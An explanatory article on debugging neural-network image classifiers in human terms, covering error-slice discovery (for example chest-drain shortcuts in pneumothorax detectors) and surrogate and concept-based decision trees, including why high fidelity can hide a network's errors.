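# Semantic debugging of neural networks: decision trees, latent-space classifiers and error-slice discovery

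## What does it mean to debug a neural network in human terms?

Semantic debugging means finding out, in terms a person can understand, what a trained neural network relies on and where it goes wrong. A programmer can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code, but a neural network's behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights set during training, few of which mean anything to a reader on their own. Researchers therefore look for faults linked to things people can name, such as a kind of patient, a type of background or an incidental object in the picture. Most of the work so far concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label from a fixed list.

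The field's standard example comes from chest X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a publicly available network trained to detect pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The network was trained on CXR14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed belonged to patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. The radiologist then labelled each pneumothorax image in the test set as with or without a drain, and the team scored the network on each group separately.

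They used the AUC, the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The overall AUC was 0.87, in line with the published figure for this type of network, but it was 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. Drains are a treatment, so the network did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a correct answer because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

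The overall score did not reveal this because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains. Suppose a classifier finds 95% of the cases in a group that makes up 80% of the patients, and 60% of the cases in the other 20%. It finds a respectable 88% overall, and a hospital that saw only that figure would have no reason to ask about the smaller group.

The same weakness has turned up in newer networks. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on X-rays together with text, and five of them detected pneumothorax better when the patients had drains. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, did not, but this is weak evidence of robustness because it detected pneumothorax no better than chance on another collection. The latest evidence is less clear. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes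 Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on top of one of the same six models and measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The gap is small, and the drain labels are questionable. A second network had supplied them for the X-rays without pneumothorax, and three of the five images that the team inspected by eye were labelled "no drain" but plainly showed one.

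The same shortcut can also explain faults that look unrelated. Chest X-ray classifiers had long performed differently for men and women, for unclear reasons. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) noticed that men and women in the data had drains at different rates. When they evened out the rates in a test set drawn from CheXpert, another public dataset, the difference between the sexes in pneumothorax detection was no longer statistically significant.

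### Encoders, embeddings and concepts

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder turns the pixels into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image, and the head turns the embedding into a prediction. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a classifier whose embeddings have 512 numbers. The classifier's head is a single layer that computes ten weighted sums of these numbers, one for each class, and predicts the class with the highest sum. The space of all possible embeddings is called the latent space. Images that the network treats alike tend to lie close together in it, which is why so many debugging methods work on embeddings rather than pixels.

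A concept is a property a person can name. For the class "truck", Hu and colleagues list wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall as relevant concepts, and ears and tail as irrelevant ones. A slice is a group of inputs that share a concept or attribute, such as all X-rays that show a drain. An error slice is a slice on which the model does much worse than on other inputs.

The numbers in an embedding are unlabeled, so a researcher cannot look up which of the 512, or which combination of them, represents wheels. One way to find out is to have people label thousands of images for each concept. CLIP offers a way that takes less work. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. Its image encoder and text encoder map their inputs to the same latent space, so a picture and a phrase both become points there. These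 shared embeddings are called vision-language embeddings.

Training proceeds in batches. From a batch of N image-caption pairs the two encoders produce N image embeddings and N text embeddings, and the program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. For two embeddings u and v this is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles, −1 if they point in opposite directions. Of the N² similarities, N belong to true pairs. Training adjusts both encoders to raise those and to lower the other N² − N. In effect each image poses a multiple-choice question, namely which of the N captions is its own. If s(i, j) is the similarity between image i and caption j, the penalty for image i is

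−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ],

where τ is a scaling factor that training also sets. The penalty shrinks as the right caption pulls ahead of the wrong ones. A matching term asks each caption to find its image.

Once CLIP is trained, one can use it to compare an image with a phrase that nobody has used to label it. To classify an image, one embeds it along with phrases such as "A photo of a truck" and "A photo of a cat", then picks the phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. One can check for concepts the same way, replacing the class names with words like "wheels" or "ears". Later image-text encoders, such as *SigLIP 2* (2025), outperform CLIP at classifying images from phrases and at matching images with texts.

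*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of around 0.3 between images and between captions, but near zero between images and captions. Image and caption embeddings occupy separate cones in the shared space, so a raw score between an image and "wheels" is not very informative by itself. It is more informative to compare scores, such as those for "wheels" and "ears" on the same image, or those for "wheels" across two groups of images. These scores describe how CLIP represents the image, and separate evidence is needed to show that another classifier has picked up on the wheels.

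### What the network computes, and where it fails

People who debug a neural network want to know what it computes and where it fails. One way to learn what it computes is to build a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree that imitates the network in a form people can read. Another is to test which concepts an embedding contains. Methods that look for where the network fails produce a list of error slices. Feature attribution maps explain single predictions instead. They are pictures that score each part of an input by its importance to the prediction.

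We can know what a network computes without knowing where it fails, and vice versa. A pneumothorax classifier that relied entirely on chest drains would make no errors on a test set in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did, so searching for error slices would not expose the reliance. A network can also fail on night-time photographs because it was trained on few of them, without relying on any wrong feature, so finding an error slice is not enough to identify its cause.

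### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, gave the search for error slices a formal statement. Let X be an input, Y its true label and h the trained classifier. Assume that the data contain k slices, possibly overlapping, and write S(j) = 1 when an input belongs to slice j. Inputs, labels and slice memberships follow a joint probability distribution P(X, Y, S), from which the training, validation and test data are independent draws. Let ℓ be a measure of performance for which higher is better, such as accuracy. The classifier underperforms on slice j if

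E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S(j) = 1] < E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S(j) = 0] − ε.

In words, the model's average performance inside the slice is more than ε below its average performance outside it. The choice of ε depends on the application. Eyuboglu and colleagues used ten percentage points of accuracy in their experiments, so if a model had 92% accuracy outside a slice, the slice would qualify at 80% accuracy inside it but not at 85%.

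A slice discovery method receives the classifier h and n labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). It does not receive S. It returns a set of slicing functions ψ, each of which takes an input with its label and answers 1 (in the group) or 0 (outside it). The output counts as a success if for every true slice u there is some function v such that

P(S(u) = 1 | ψ(v)(X, Y) = 1) > β,

that is, if a large enough share of what the function picks out really belongs to the slice. In the X-ray example there are two true slices: collapsed lungs without drains, which the network tends to miss, and normal lungs with drains, on which it tends to raise false alarms.

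The definition requires that the model underperform on a group and that the group be coherent. Coherence is the degree to which the members of a group fit one human-understandable description. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A random handful of misclassified images has a high error rate, but as Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, the images may have nothing in common that a person could describe. "Photographs of trucks" is a coherent group, but the model may classify those images well.

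The inequality measures only underperformance. Coherence rests on the assumption that the slices in S match concepts a domain expert would recognise, and no algorithm can verify that from h and the data. Even a coherent group can exaggerate how often the model fails. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model with 90% accuracy on pictures of zebras with people. A method that returned only the misclassified 10% would wrongly suggest that the model always fails on such pictures.

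Another limit is the assumption that all the data come from one distribution. If a hospital's records contain no children, slice discovery on those records will not reveal that the classifier fails on children.

### Why error slices arise

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published failures and sorted the causes into rare subgroups, spurious correlations and noisy labels.

Training minimises an average penalty over all examples. A subgroup that makes up 1% of them contributes little to the average, so the network can get the subgroup wrong without raising the average much. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a hip-fracture detector that found 98.1% of fractures overall but 91.1% of cervical fractures, which accounted for 81 of the 643 cases. The same effect appears on a larger scale in speech recognition. Commercial systems do worse on African American speakers, whose speech is scarce in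 the training recordings, according to the survey by Eyuboglu and colleagues.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the data but not in the task itself. The chest drain is one example. Another is the violet ink that dermatologists often use to mark suspicious skin lesions before photographing them. Classifiers learned to associate the ink with melanoma and did worse on lesions without it. When a label Y is correlated with a feature C in this way, errors are concentrated in the cases where one appears without the other.

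Noisy labels produce error slices when the mistakes cluster. For example, annotators from one country may misread street signs in another. In MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labeled "normal" or "abnormal", the original labels marked only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease as abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures. A network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained on these labels reached an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 on degenerative disease. If the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels, a model that gives the right answer will count as wrong.

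Real cases do not always fit one category. Degenerative disease is also hard to see on an X-ray, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues treat subtle visual signs as a separate cause. Their hip-fracture detector found only 90.0% of the subtle fractures. The scheme of Eyuboglu and colleagues has no category for slices that are simply difficult, although practitioners will encounter them.

### Ways to carve up a latent space

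Experts can list and label the important subgroups in advance, but they will find only the ones they thought of. They can also read through the errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but this depends heavily on their noticing the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an algorithm. They grouped the embeddings of the pneumothorax images with k-means, a standard clustering method, and compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so the clustering came close to the radiologist's discovery without any drain labels. The method failed on MURA, where images with metal implants made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

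Later slice discovery methods refine this recipe. Plumb and colleagues describe them by three design choices:

| Method | Representation | Dimensionality reduction | Hypothesis class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | Variational autoencoder | None | Linear model |
| GEORGE | The classifier's own embedding | UMAP, at most 2 dimensions | Gaussian kernels |
| Spotlight | The classifier's own embedding | None | Gaussian kernels |
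| Barlow | Embedding from an adversarially robust network | None | Decision tree |
| Domino | CLIP embedding | PCA, 128 dimensions | Gaussian kernels |
| PlaneSpot | The classifier's own embedding | scvis, 2 dimensions | Gaussian kernels |

The representation is the embedding in which the method searches for slices. It may come from the classifier under study or from another network, such as a variational autoencoder (which learns to compress images and rebuild them) or one trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its inputs. Dimensionality reduction, with a procedure such as UMAP, PCA or scvis, shortens the embedding because groups are generally easier to find among a few numbers than among hundreds. The hypothesis class is the set of shapes a slice can take. Domino, GEORGE and Spotlight are still baselines for new methods such as *CB-SLICE* (2026).

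Decision trees, linear classifiers and mixture models divide the same space in different ways. A decision tree compares one coordinate at a time with a threshold, so its slices are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. A linear classifier draws one flat boundary, at any angle, with the suspected failures on one side. A mixture model covers the space with overlapping Gaussian clouds and gives each input a probability of belonging to each cloud. Olesen and colleagues, who extended the table, add a method that trains a support vector machine (in its basic form, a linear classifier) on CLIP embeddings. A person can read a box as a short list of conditions if the coordinates mean something. A cloud can follow a tight group of similar images more closely than a box can, but someone still has to work out what the images share.

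None of these shapes can isolate a slice whose members are scattered across the latent space, so the choice of representation matters a great deal. Olesen and colleagues chose the classifier's own embedding because it holds only information that the head can use. An outside embedding such as CLIP's may preserve distinctions that the classifier discards, and it supplies words for describing them. But a group that is close together in CLIP's embedding may not correspond to anything in the network under study.

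## Can a decision tree stand in for a trained network?

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests. Each internal node holds one test, such as "is the maximum heart rate below 150?", and the result determines which branch the input follows. The input ends at a leaf, which holds a prediction or, in the version *ReasonX* (2026) describes, an estimated probability for each class. The tests along the path form a rule, such as "maximum heart rate below 150 and age over 60, therefore heart disease". This rule fully explains why the tree gave its answer, which makes trees attractive as surrogates.

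Algorithms such as CART and C4.5 grow a tree from labelled examples. At each node they try many tests, keep the one that best separates the classes, and repeat this on the resulting groups. A surrogate tree is grown the same way, but with the network's predictions in place of the true labels. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate's output matches the network's, as distinct from accuracy, the share on which a model's output is correct.

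Some researchers want a tree that can replace the network, so they care most about the tree's accuracy. In debugging, the network stays in use and the tree has to describe its behavior, including its mistakes.

### Growing a tree by querying the network

Each split in an ordinary decision tree divides the training examples, so the lowest tests may be based on only a handful of them. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), pointed out that a trained network removes this shortage because it can label any constructed input. Their algorithm, TREPAN, treats the network as a black box and works with any architecture.

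TREPAN first has the network label the training examples. It then keeps a queue of leaves that it could expand and always picks the one with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those inputs. The product is the share of all inputs that arrive at the node and receive the wrong imitation there. A leaf with 30% of the inputs and 90% fidelity scores 0.03. One with 10% of the inputs and 60% fidelity scores 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first. Most tree algorithms finish one branch before they start the next, which would be wasteful here because TREPAN stops at a preset size.

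TREPAN uses at least 1,000 examples to choose a test for the node. If fewer training examples reach the node, it generates the rest by drawing a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path from the root. The network labels these too. TREPAN scores single-feature tests by their gain ratio, which measures how much a test reduces uncertainty about the class relative to how finely it divides the data.

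The search then builds an m-of-n test, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n listed conditions, starting from the best of these tests. For example, "at least 2 of {a, not b, c}" covers three combinations that an ordinary tree would need several nodes to express. The search adds one condition at a time, either leaving m unchanged or raising it by one, and continues while the gain ratio improves. A node remains a leaf if the queries show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it belong to one class. The experiments limited the tree to 15 internal nodes.

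Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 units. The tasks were diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters and protein-coding regions in DNA, and classifying members of Congress by their votes.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
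| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

On all four tasks, the trees that learned from the network were more accurate than the C4.5 trees that learned from the true labels. The difference was statistically significant on every task except promoters. The trees that learned from the network also had fewer nodes, but their m-of-n tests are longer to read. On the heart-disease task, they contained 20.8 conditions on average, compared with 17.5 for C4.5. On the promoters task, the tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network's predictions.

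The method suits tables of meaningful features better than images. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur. An image made this way would look like static. A test on the brightness of a single pixel would also mean little to a reader.

### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, designed a tree whose tests take in the whole input at once. Each inner node i has a filter wᵢ, with one weight for every input value, and a bias bᵢ. For images, the filter is itself a picture that a person can inspect. An input x takes the right-hand branch with probability

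pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x · wᵢ + bᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The factor β is an inverse temperature. The larger it is, the closer the gate comes to a plain yes or no. Each leaf ℓ holds a fixed probability distribution over the classes,

Qₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ),

whose parameters a are set in training and do not depend on the input. The probability Pℓ(x) of arriving at a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along the path.

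Frosst and Hinton use the distribution at the most probable leaf as the prediction and the list of filters on the path to that leaf as the explanation. Averaging over all the leaves is slightly more accurate, but then every filter in the tree contributes to the prediction, which in a full tree of depth 8 means 255 filters rather than 8.

Gradient descent adjusts all the filters and leaves together, in a tree whose size is fixed beforehand. The loss printed in the paper as equation 3 takes the logarithm of a sum that is never positive, so it is undefined. The accompanying text describes a cross-entropy for each leaf, weighted by the probability of reaching it:

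L(x) = −Σℓ Pℓ(x) Σₖ Tₖ log Qₖ(ℓ),

where T is the target distribution and Q(ℓ) is the distribution at leaf ℓ.

Suppose a tree has a single gate, a left leaf (0.9, 0.1) and a right leaf (0.2, 0.8), and the target is (0.3, 0.7). The cross-entropy is 1.64 at the left leaf and 0.64 at the right one. If x · w + b = 0.5 and β = 1, the input goes right with probability 0.62, and the loss is 0.62 × 0.64 + 0.38 × 1.64, or about 1.02. Raising β to 10 increases that probability to 0.993 and reduces the loss to about 0.65. If x · w + b were −0.5 instead, the input would be more likely to go left, to the worse leaf, and the same increase in β would raise the loss from 1.26 to 1.64.

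Sharp gates can stall training. If a gate sends nearly every input the same way, the slope of σ is close to zero and gradient descent barely changes the filter. Frosst and Hinton therefore added a balance penalty. For node i, let αᵢ be the average probability of going right, weighted by each input's probability of reaching the node:

αᵢ = Σₓ Pᵢ(x) pᵢ(x) / Σₓ Pᵢ(x).

The penalty is

C = −λ Σᵢ [0.5 log αᵢ + 0.5 log(1 − αᵢ)].

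A node that splits its inputs evenly contributes 0.69λ to the penalty, while one that sends 99% of them one way contributes 2.31λ. An even split makes less sense near the bottom of the tree, where a node may handle two classes of unequal size, so λ halves with each level of depth.

The tree learns from the network by training on targets that mix the true label with the probabilities that the network assigns to all the classes. These soft targets carry more information than a bare label such as "3", for instance that a particular 3 looks rather like an 8.

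On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels alone and 96.76% with soft targets. The network reached 99.21%, so distillation closed about half the gap. Distillation also raised accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60% on Connect4, where the task is to predict the outcome of a game from the board, and from 78.0% to 81.0% on Letter, which describes capital letters by simple numerical attributes. The Letter result was still far below the 95.9% reached by the group of networks that supplied the targets.

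Some of the filters are easy to interpret. One near the bottom of an MNIST tree separates 3s from 8s by the two areas of ink that would close the loops of the 8. The first filter of the Connect4 tree separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. But Frosst and Hinton did not check whether the network makes the same distinctions. They meant the tree to replace the network at prediction time, and they say that the tree "works in a completely different way".

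The design is still in use. *Soft Decision Tree classifier* (Shamir, 2025) provides a version for PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. Soft gates also help in LIME, a method that fits a simple surrogate to a network's behaviour around one input. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that the fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell once the network had more than two or three layers, while that of soft trees remained high. An ordinary tree cuts the space parallel to its axes, so it needs many cuts to follow a slanted or curved boundary.

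### Matching answers, different mistakes

Frosst and Hinton give no fidelity figure for MNIST, but the reported accuracies imply that the distilled tree and the network agree on between about 96.0% and 97.6% of test images. Per 10,000 images, the tree makes 324 errors and the network makes 79. Agreement is highest if the tree repeats all 79 of the network's errors, with the same wrong answers, and adds 245 of its own. It is lowest if the two never err on the same image, because they then disagree on 324 + 79 = 403 images.

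Fidelity is high in both cases, but the tree reproduces all of the network's mistakes in one and none in the other. In both, at least 245 of the tree's 324 errors, about three quarters, are not errors the network makes. Someone who studied the tree's failures to learn about the network's would mostly be studying the wrong images. A hypothetical surrogate that always gave the correct digit would have a fidelity of 99.21%, higher than this tree could reach, but would reproduce none of the network's errors.

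When there are only two classes, the published figures determine exactly how often the tree and the network make the same errors. They disagree whenever just one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement equals the sum of their error rates minus twice the rate of shared errors. By this calculation, the TREPAN tree for voting reproduced about 83% of the network's errors. The tree for protein coding reproduced only about 58%, despite a fidelity of 92.4%, and the one for promoters about 40%.

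Fidelity is an average, so it reveals less about a network's errors as the network becomes more accurate and those errors count for less. *ReasonX* breaks up this average by giving each leaf its own fidelity, the estimated probability that the network makes the same prediction as the leaf, so a user can see which rules to distrust. Other methods grow the tree directly on the network's errors instead of imitating its ordinary predictions.

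Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, made a related criticism using linear surrogates rather than trees. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions (an R² of 0.92). It accounted for only 67% of the variation in the true costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear model fitted to the data. The surrogate had missed what made the network better than a linear model.

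That gap is suspiciously large. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the same data, the figures would imply that about 85% of the network's squared error followed a simple linear trend. Correcting for that trend would have raised the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. Training usually removes such a simple error, so part of the gap may come from how the linear models were fitted.

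Eshbaugh's second example does not depend on this. A network learned to predict Californian house prices using only data from the middle 80% of the income range. Its linear surrogate had nearly the same fidelity in that range as in the richest 10%, with an R² of about 0.65. But the surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle range and better than the network among the richest. Fidelity alone would not have shown that the network had become unreliable on unfamiliar data.

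High fidelity also doesn't show which features the network relies on. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) discusses the Rashomon effect, in which models that perform about equally well rely on different features. If almost every image of a collapsed lung in a dataset also shows a chest drain, a tree that tests for the drain will agree with a network that relies on the edge of the lung. The two will disagree only on unusual images, such as those of untreated patients.

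### When a network contains a tree

Even when a small decision tree computes exactly the same function as a network, finding that tree by only querying the network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, proved that an algorithm can find the tree efficiently if it can also use the network's internal activations and these represent the tree's intermediate steps in a simple form.

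In this theorem the inputs are lists of d yes/no features, and φ(x) is an embedding made up of the activations of all the network's internal neurons. An intermediate step of the tree is the set S of conditions between the root and some node. Let AND_S(x) be 1 if x meets all of these conditions and 0 otherwise. The theorem assumes that for every such S there is a list of weights w_S, of length at most τ, with

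w_S · φ(x) = AND_S(x) for all x.

In other words, one can read off whether an input has reached a given node by taking a weighted sum of the network's activations.

The algorithm first searches for these steps. It begins with single conditions and fits a linear function of φ(x), called a linear probe, to each. It discards the conditions for which the probe fails, extends the others by one further condition in every possible way, and tests again. An exhaustive search would have to examine a number of combinations that grows roughly as dᵏ for k conditions. Boix-Adserà proved that at most

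2^(3k+4) · τ² · E[‖φ(x)‖²]

combinations of k conditions can pass the probe, so the search stays manageable. The algorithm then assembles the surviving combinations into the tree that agrees with the network most often. It does this by dynamic programming, which solves the problem for small subtrees and reuses the solutions in larger ones.

For any ε and δ, the result is a tree T for which

P[T(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

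with probability at least 1 − δ, where f is the network. This guarantees a fidelity of at least 1 − ε. If all inputs are equally likely, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree, the size of the network and the other parameters. For other distributions it can also grow with 2ʳ, where r is the depth of the tree, so deep trees may be out of reach.

Boix-Adserà tried the algorithm on networks that had learned random trees of depth 2 to 5 over 100 features. At depth 5, four of the five recovered trees gave the correct answer on all inputs (to two decimal places) and the fifth on 97%. The search used about 540,000 probes, or 0.02% of what an exhaustive search would need. With about 8,000 probes, the recovered trees were right on only 69% to 81% of inputs.

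These networks were trained to compute small trees, and Boix-Adserà notes that networks often learn functions that no small tree can express. The theorem shows that a tree hidden in a network can be recovered if the activations represent it linearly, but it gives no reason to expect a small tree inside a typical image classifier.

### Exact trees and readable trees

One can also convert a network into a tree with perfect fidelity. In many networks, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive (the neuron is on) or outputs zero if it is not (the neuron is off). For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the computation up to the output layer is linear. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, use this to build a tree with one level per neuron. Each node tests whether its neuron is on, and each leaf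 holds the linear function for the resulting pattern. The tree gives the same outputs as the network up to rounding, so it makes all of the network's mistakes.

Such a tree is rarely readable. The number of possible paths doubles with every hidden neuron, so five neurons give 32 paths and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Monke and colleagues' algorithm, RENTT, builds only the paths that training examples follow, and adds others if new inputs require them. Even so, they estimate that a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory. Every test in the tree also involves a weighted sum of all the input features. Monke and colleagues call the trees "possibly too complex to understand" and summarise them as an importance score for each feature.

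Approximate trees face a milder form of the same trade-off. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a network that chooses how to reconfigure a power grid into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree matched the network's first choice in 78.3% of test situations, and agreement within the top three choices was 99.9%. That may be good enough for running a grid, where several actions can be acceptable, but the tree still misidentifies the network's preferred action more than one time in five. A random forest of 100 trees and 190,628 total nodes matched the first choice only 63.3% of the time, so adding nodes does not always increase fidelity.

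Some trees are meant for software to check. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees with about 1,800 internal nodes at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. These are too large for a person to read in full, but a list of the features they test most often gives a rough idea of what drives the decisions.

A tree can also stay small by covering only the cases where it has proved reliable. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), the tree starts with short rules taken from the answers of its teacher, a language model. When a new answer contradicts a rule, the algorithm splits the rule at the first feature on which the two cases differ. The system uses a rule only after the teacher has confirmed it in more than one episode, and sends all other cases back to the teacher. The tree is therefore not a complete surrogate, but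 it is clear where it does not apply.

### A tree needs the right features

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026), in *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, tested how well models can tell from a degree-five polynomial's coefficients whether it has one, three or five real roots. The correct answers are known. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. A network given only the coefficients reached 84.3%, and a decision tree reached 59.9%.

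They then added a feature of their own, which counts how often the polynomial changes sign from one turning point to the next, and the tree's score rose to 84.2%. They also trained a network on 63 hand-made features, including this one, and distilled it into a tree. That tree had a fidelity of 98.9% and a balanced accuracy of 84.6%, against 87.0% for the network. A tree trained directly on the same features scored only 68.2%. Distillation helped a great deal, but it could not have found a short rule without the sign-change count, which made up almost all of the rule and accounted for 97.5% of the measured feature importance.

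The tree's disagreements with the network must have been concentrated in the rarer classes, which shows that a surrogate can have error slices of its own. The tree disagreed with the network on 1.1% of inputs, so its ordinary accuracy could be at most 1.1 points lower, but its balanced accuracy was 2.4 points lower.

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub also tested whether networks trained on raw coefficients had learned an exact rule. They used polynomials of degree two to four, for which exact formulas exist, and made the coefficients up to ten times larger than in training. Trees that used the formulas stayed at 100%, while the network for degree four fell from 95.4% to 83.1%. The networks had apparently learned an approximation that held within the range of their training data. A tree with a simple rule can match such a network closely on familiar inputs and still wrongly suggest that the network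 follows that rule. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub did not examine the networks' internal activations, so the networks might contain an exact rule in a form that these tests could not detect.

An image classifier's raw features are pixels, but the useful features for a tree would be concepts such as "wheels". Building a tree on concepts first requires a way to measure them in the network.

### Trees that people can edit

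Most surrogates are for reading only, so a doctor who sees a rule that makes no medical sense cannot use the tree to correct the network. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) present CoExplain, a system that allows such corrections. It distils a network into a tree by training the tree on the network's predictions, then translates the tree back into a network after a user has edited it.

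To translate the tree into a network, CoExplain turns each test into a pair of neurons, one for "true" and one for "false". If p and q are the outputs for two tests on the same path, a further neuron computes max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 only when both are 1. Where several paths lead to the same prediction, an output neuron adds their outputs and caps the total at 1. CoExplain can then retrain the network on data, either adjusting only the thresholds or reorganising the whole tree, with penalties for departing from the user's predictions and tree structure.

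Chen and colleagues tested this with 43 people on tasks about income, house prices and heart disease. One group could only read the tree, another edited it by hand, and a third edited it with CoExplain's suggestions. Participants then predicted the model's output. For heart disease, with the tree in view, the readers were right 74.4% of the time, the manual editors 92.8% and the CoExplain users 93.9%. For house prices, seeing the tree barely helped the readers, who scored 61.6% without it and 61.9% with it. The trees had an average fidelity of about 97%, so a faithful tree does not by itself give people a working understanding of the model.

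The advantage of editing is harder to interpret because the groups predicted different models. The editors predicted a model that followed rules they had just written, while the readers predicted a network trained on data deliberately made to differ from the background rules they had been given. The experiment shows that people can predict a model they have helped to shape, but not that editing helps them understand an existing network.

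Editing also reduced accuracy on data like the original network's training data. The read-only model scored 78.9% on these data, compared with 59.8% after manual editing and 69.9% with CoExplain. On data that matched the background rules, the read-only model was the least accurate, at 49.5%, compared with 71.4% after manual editing and 75.7% with CoExplain. Editing adds the editor's knowledge to the model, including any mistakes in it.

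The tasks used only four or five attributes each, and the trees had at most four levels. CoExplain does not work directly on images, because a user cannot sensibly edit a rule about pixels. Chen and colleagues propose extracting concepts first and building the tree on those. They tried this in a small demonstration on heart recordings, using measurements such as the duration of each phase of the heartbeat.

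## Can a tree be built from the concepts inside the network?

A decision tree that tests pixels is hard to interpret because the same pixel may fall on a truck's wheel in one photograph and on the road in the next. The filters of a soft decision tree cover the whole image, but they also compare fixed positions, so they suit centred digits better than photographs. Other researchers have therefore tested the network's hidden layers instead, and tried to give each test a name such as "wheels".

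### Reading concepts from hidden activations

In *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019) trained separate classifiers to detect concepts in a network's hidden layers, without changing those layers. They used ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and BRODEN, a collection of over 60,000 images labelled for objects, materials, colours and scenes. For each of about 200 concepts, they trained a linear classifier to tell from the activations whether the concept was present in the image. They kept the classifiers that were right at least 75% of the time.

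They then ran a different set of images through the network and turned each one into a list of yes/no answers from the concept classifiers. They trained an ordinary decision tree to predict the network's output from these lists. With four classes (flower, dog, car and person), a tree of depth 5 matched the network on 91% of images. In this tree, "wheel" leads to "car", and "eyebrow" without "wheel" leads to "person".

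Suppose a similar tree imitates a network that recognises trucks, planes and birds. The tree first tests for "wings" and predicts a truck if there are none. If there are wings, it tests for "wheels" and predicts a plane if there are wheels and a bird otherwise. If a photograph shows a plane landing with its wheels in shadow, the detectors may find wings but no wheels, in which case the tree predicts a bird. We can trace the error to the "wheels" detector, and correcting its output changes the prediction to "plane".

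We can learn little about the network from this until we know its own prediction. If the network predicted "plane", only the surrogate was wrong. If it also predicted "bird", it may have failed to detect the wheels too, or the sky in the background may have caused the error. To find out what the network used, we would have to alter the wheels in the photograph or in the activations and run the network again.

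Detector errors also accumulate. If each detector is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the tree recognises 90% of trucks but only 81% of planes and birds, which depend on two detectors being right. With equal numbers of each class, the tree would match a perfect network on 84% of images, even though its rule is correct.

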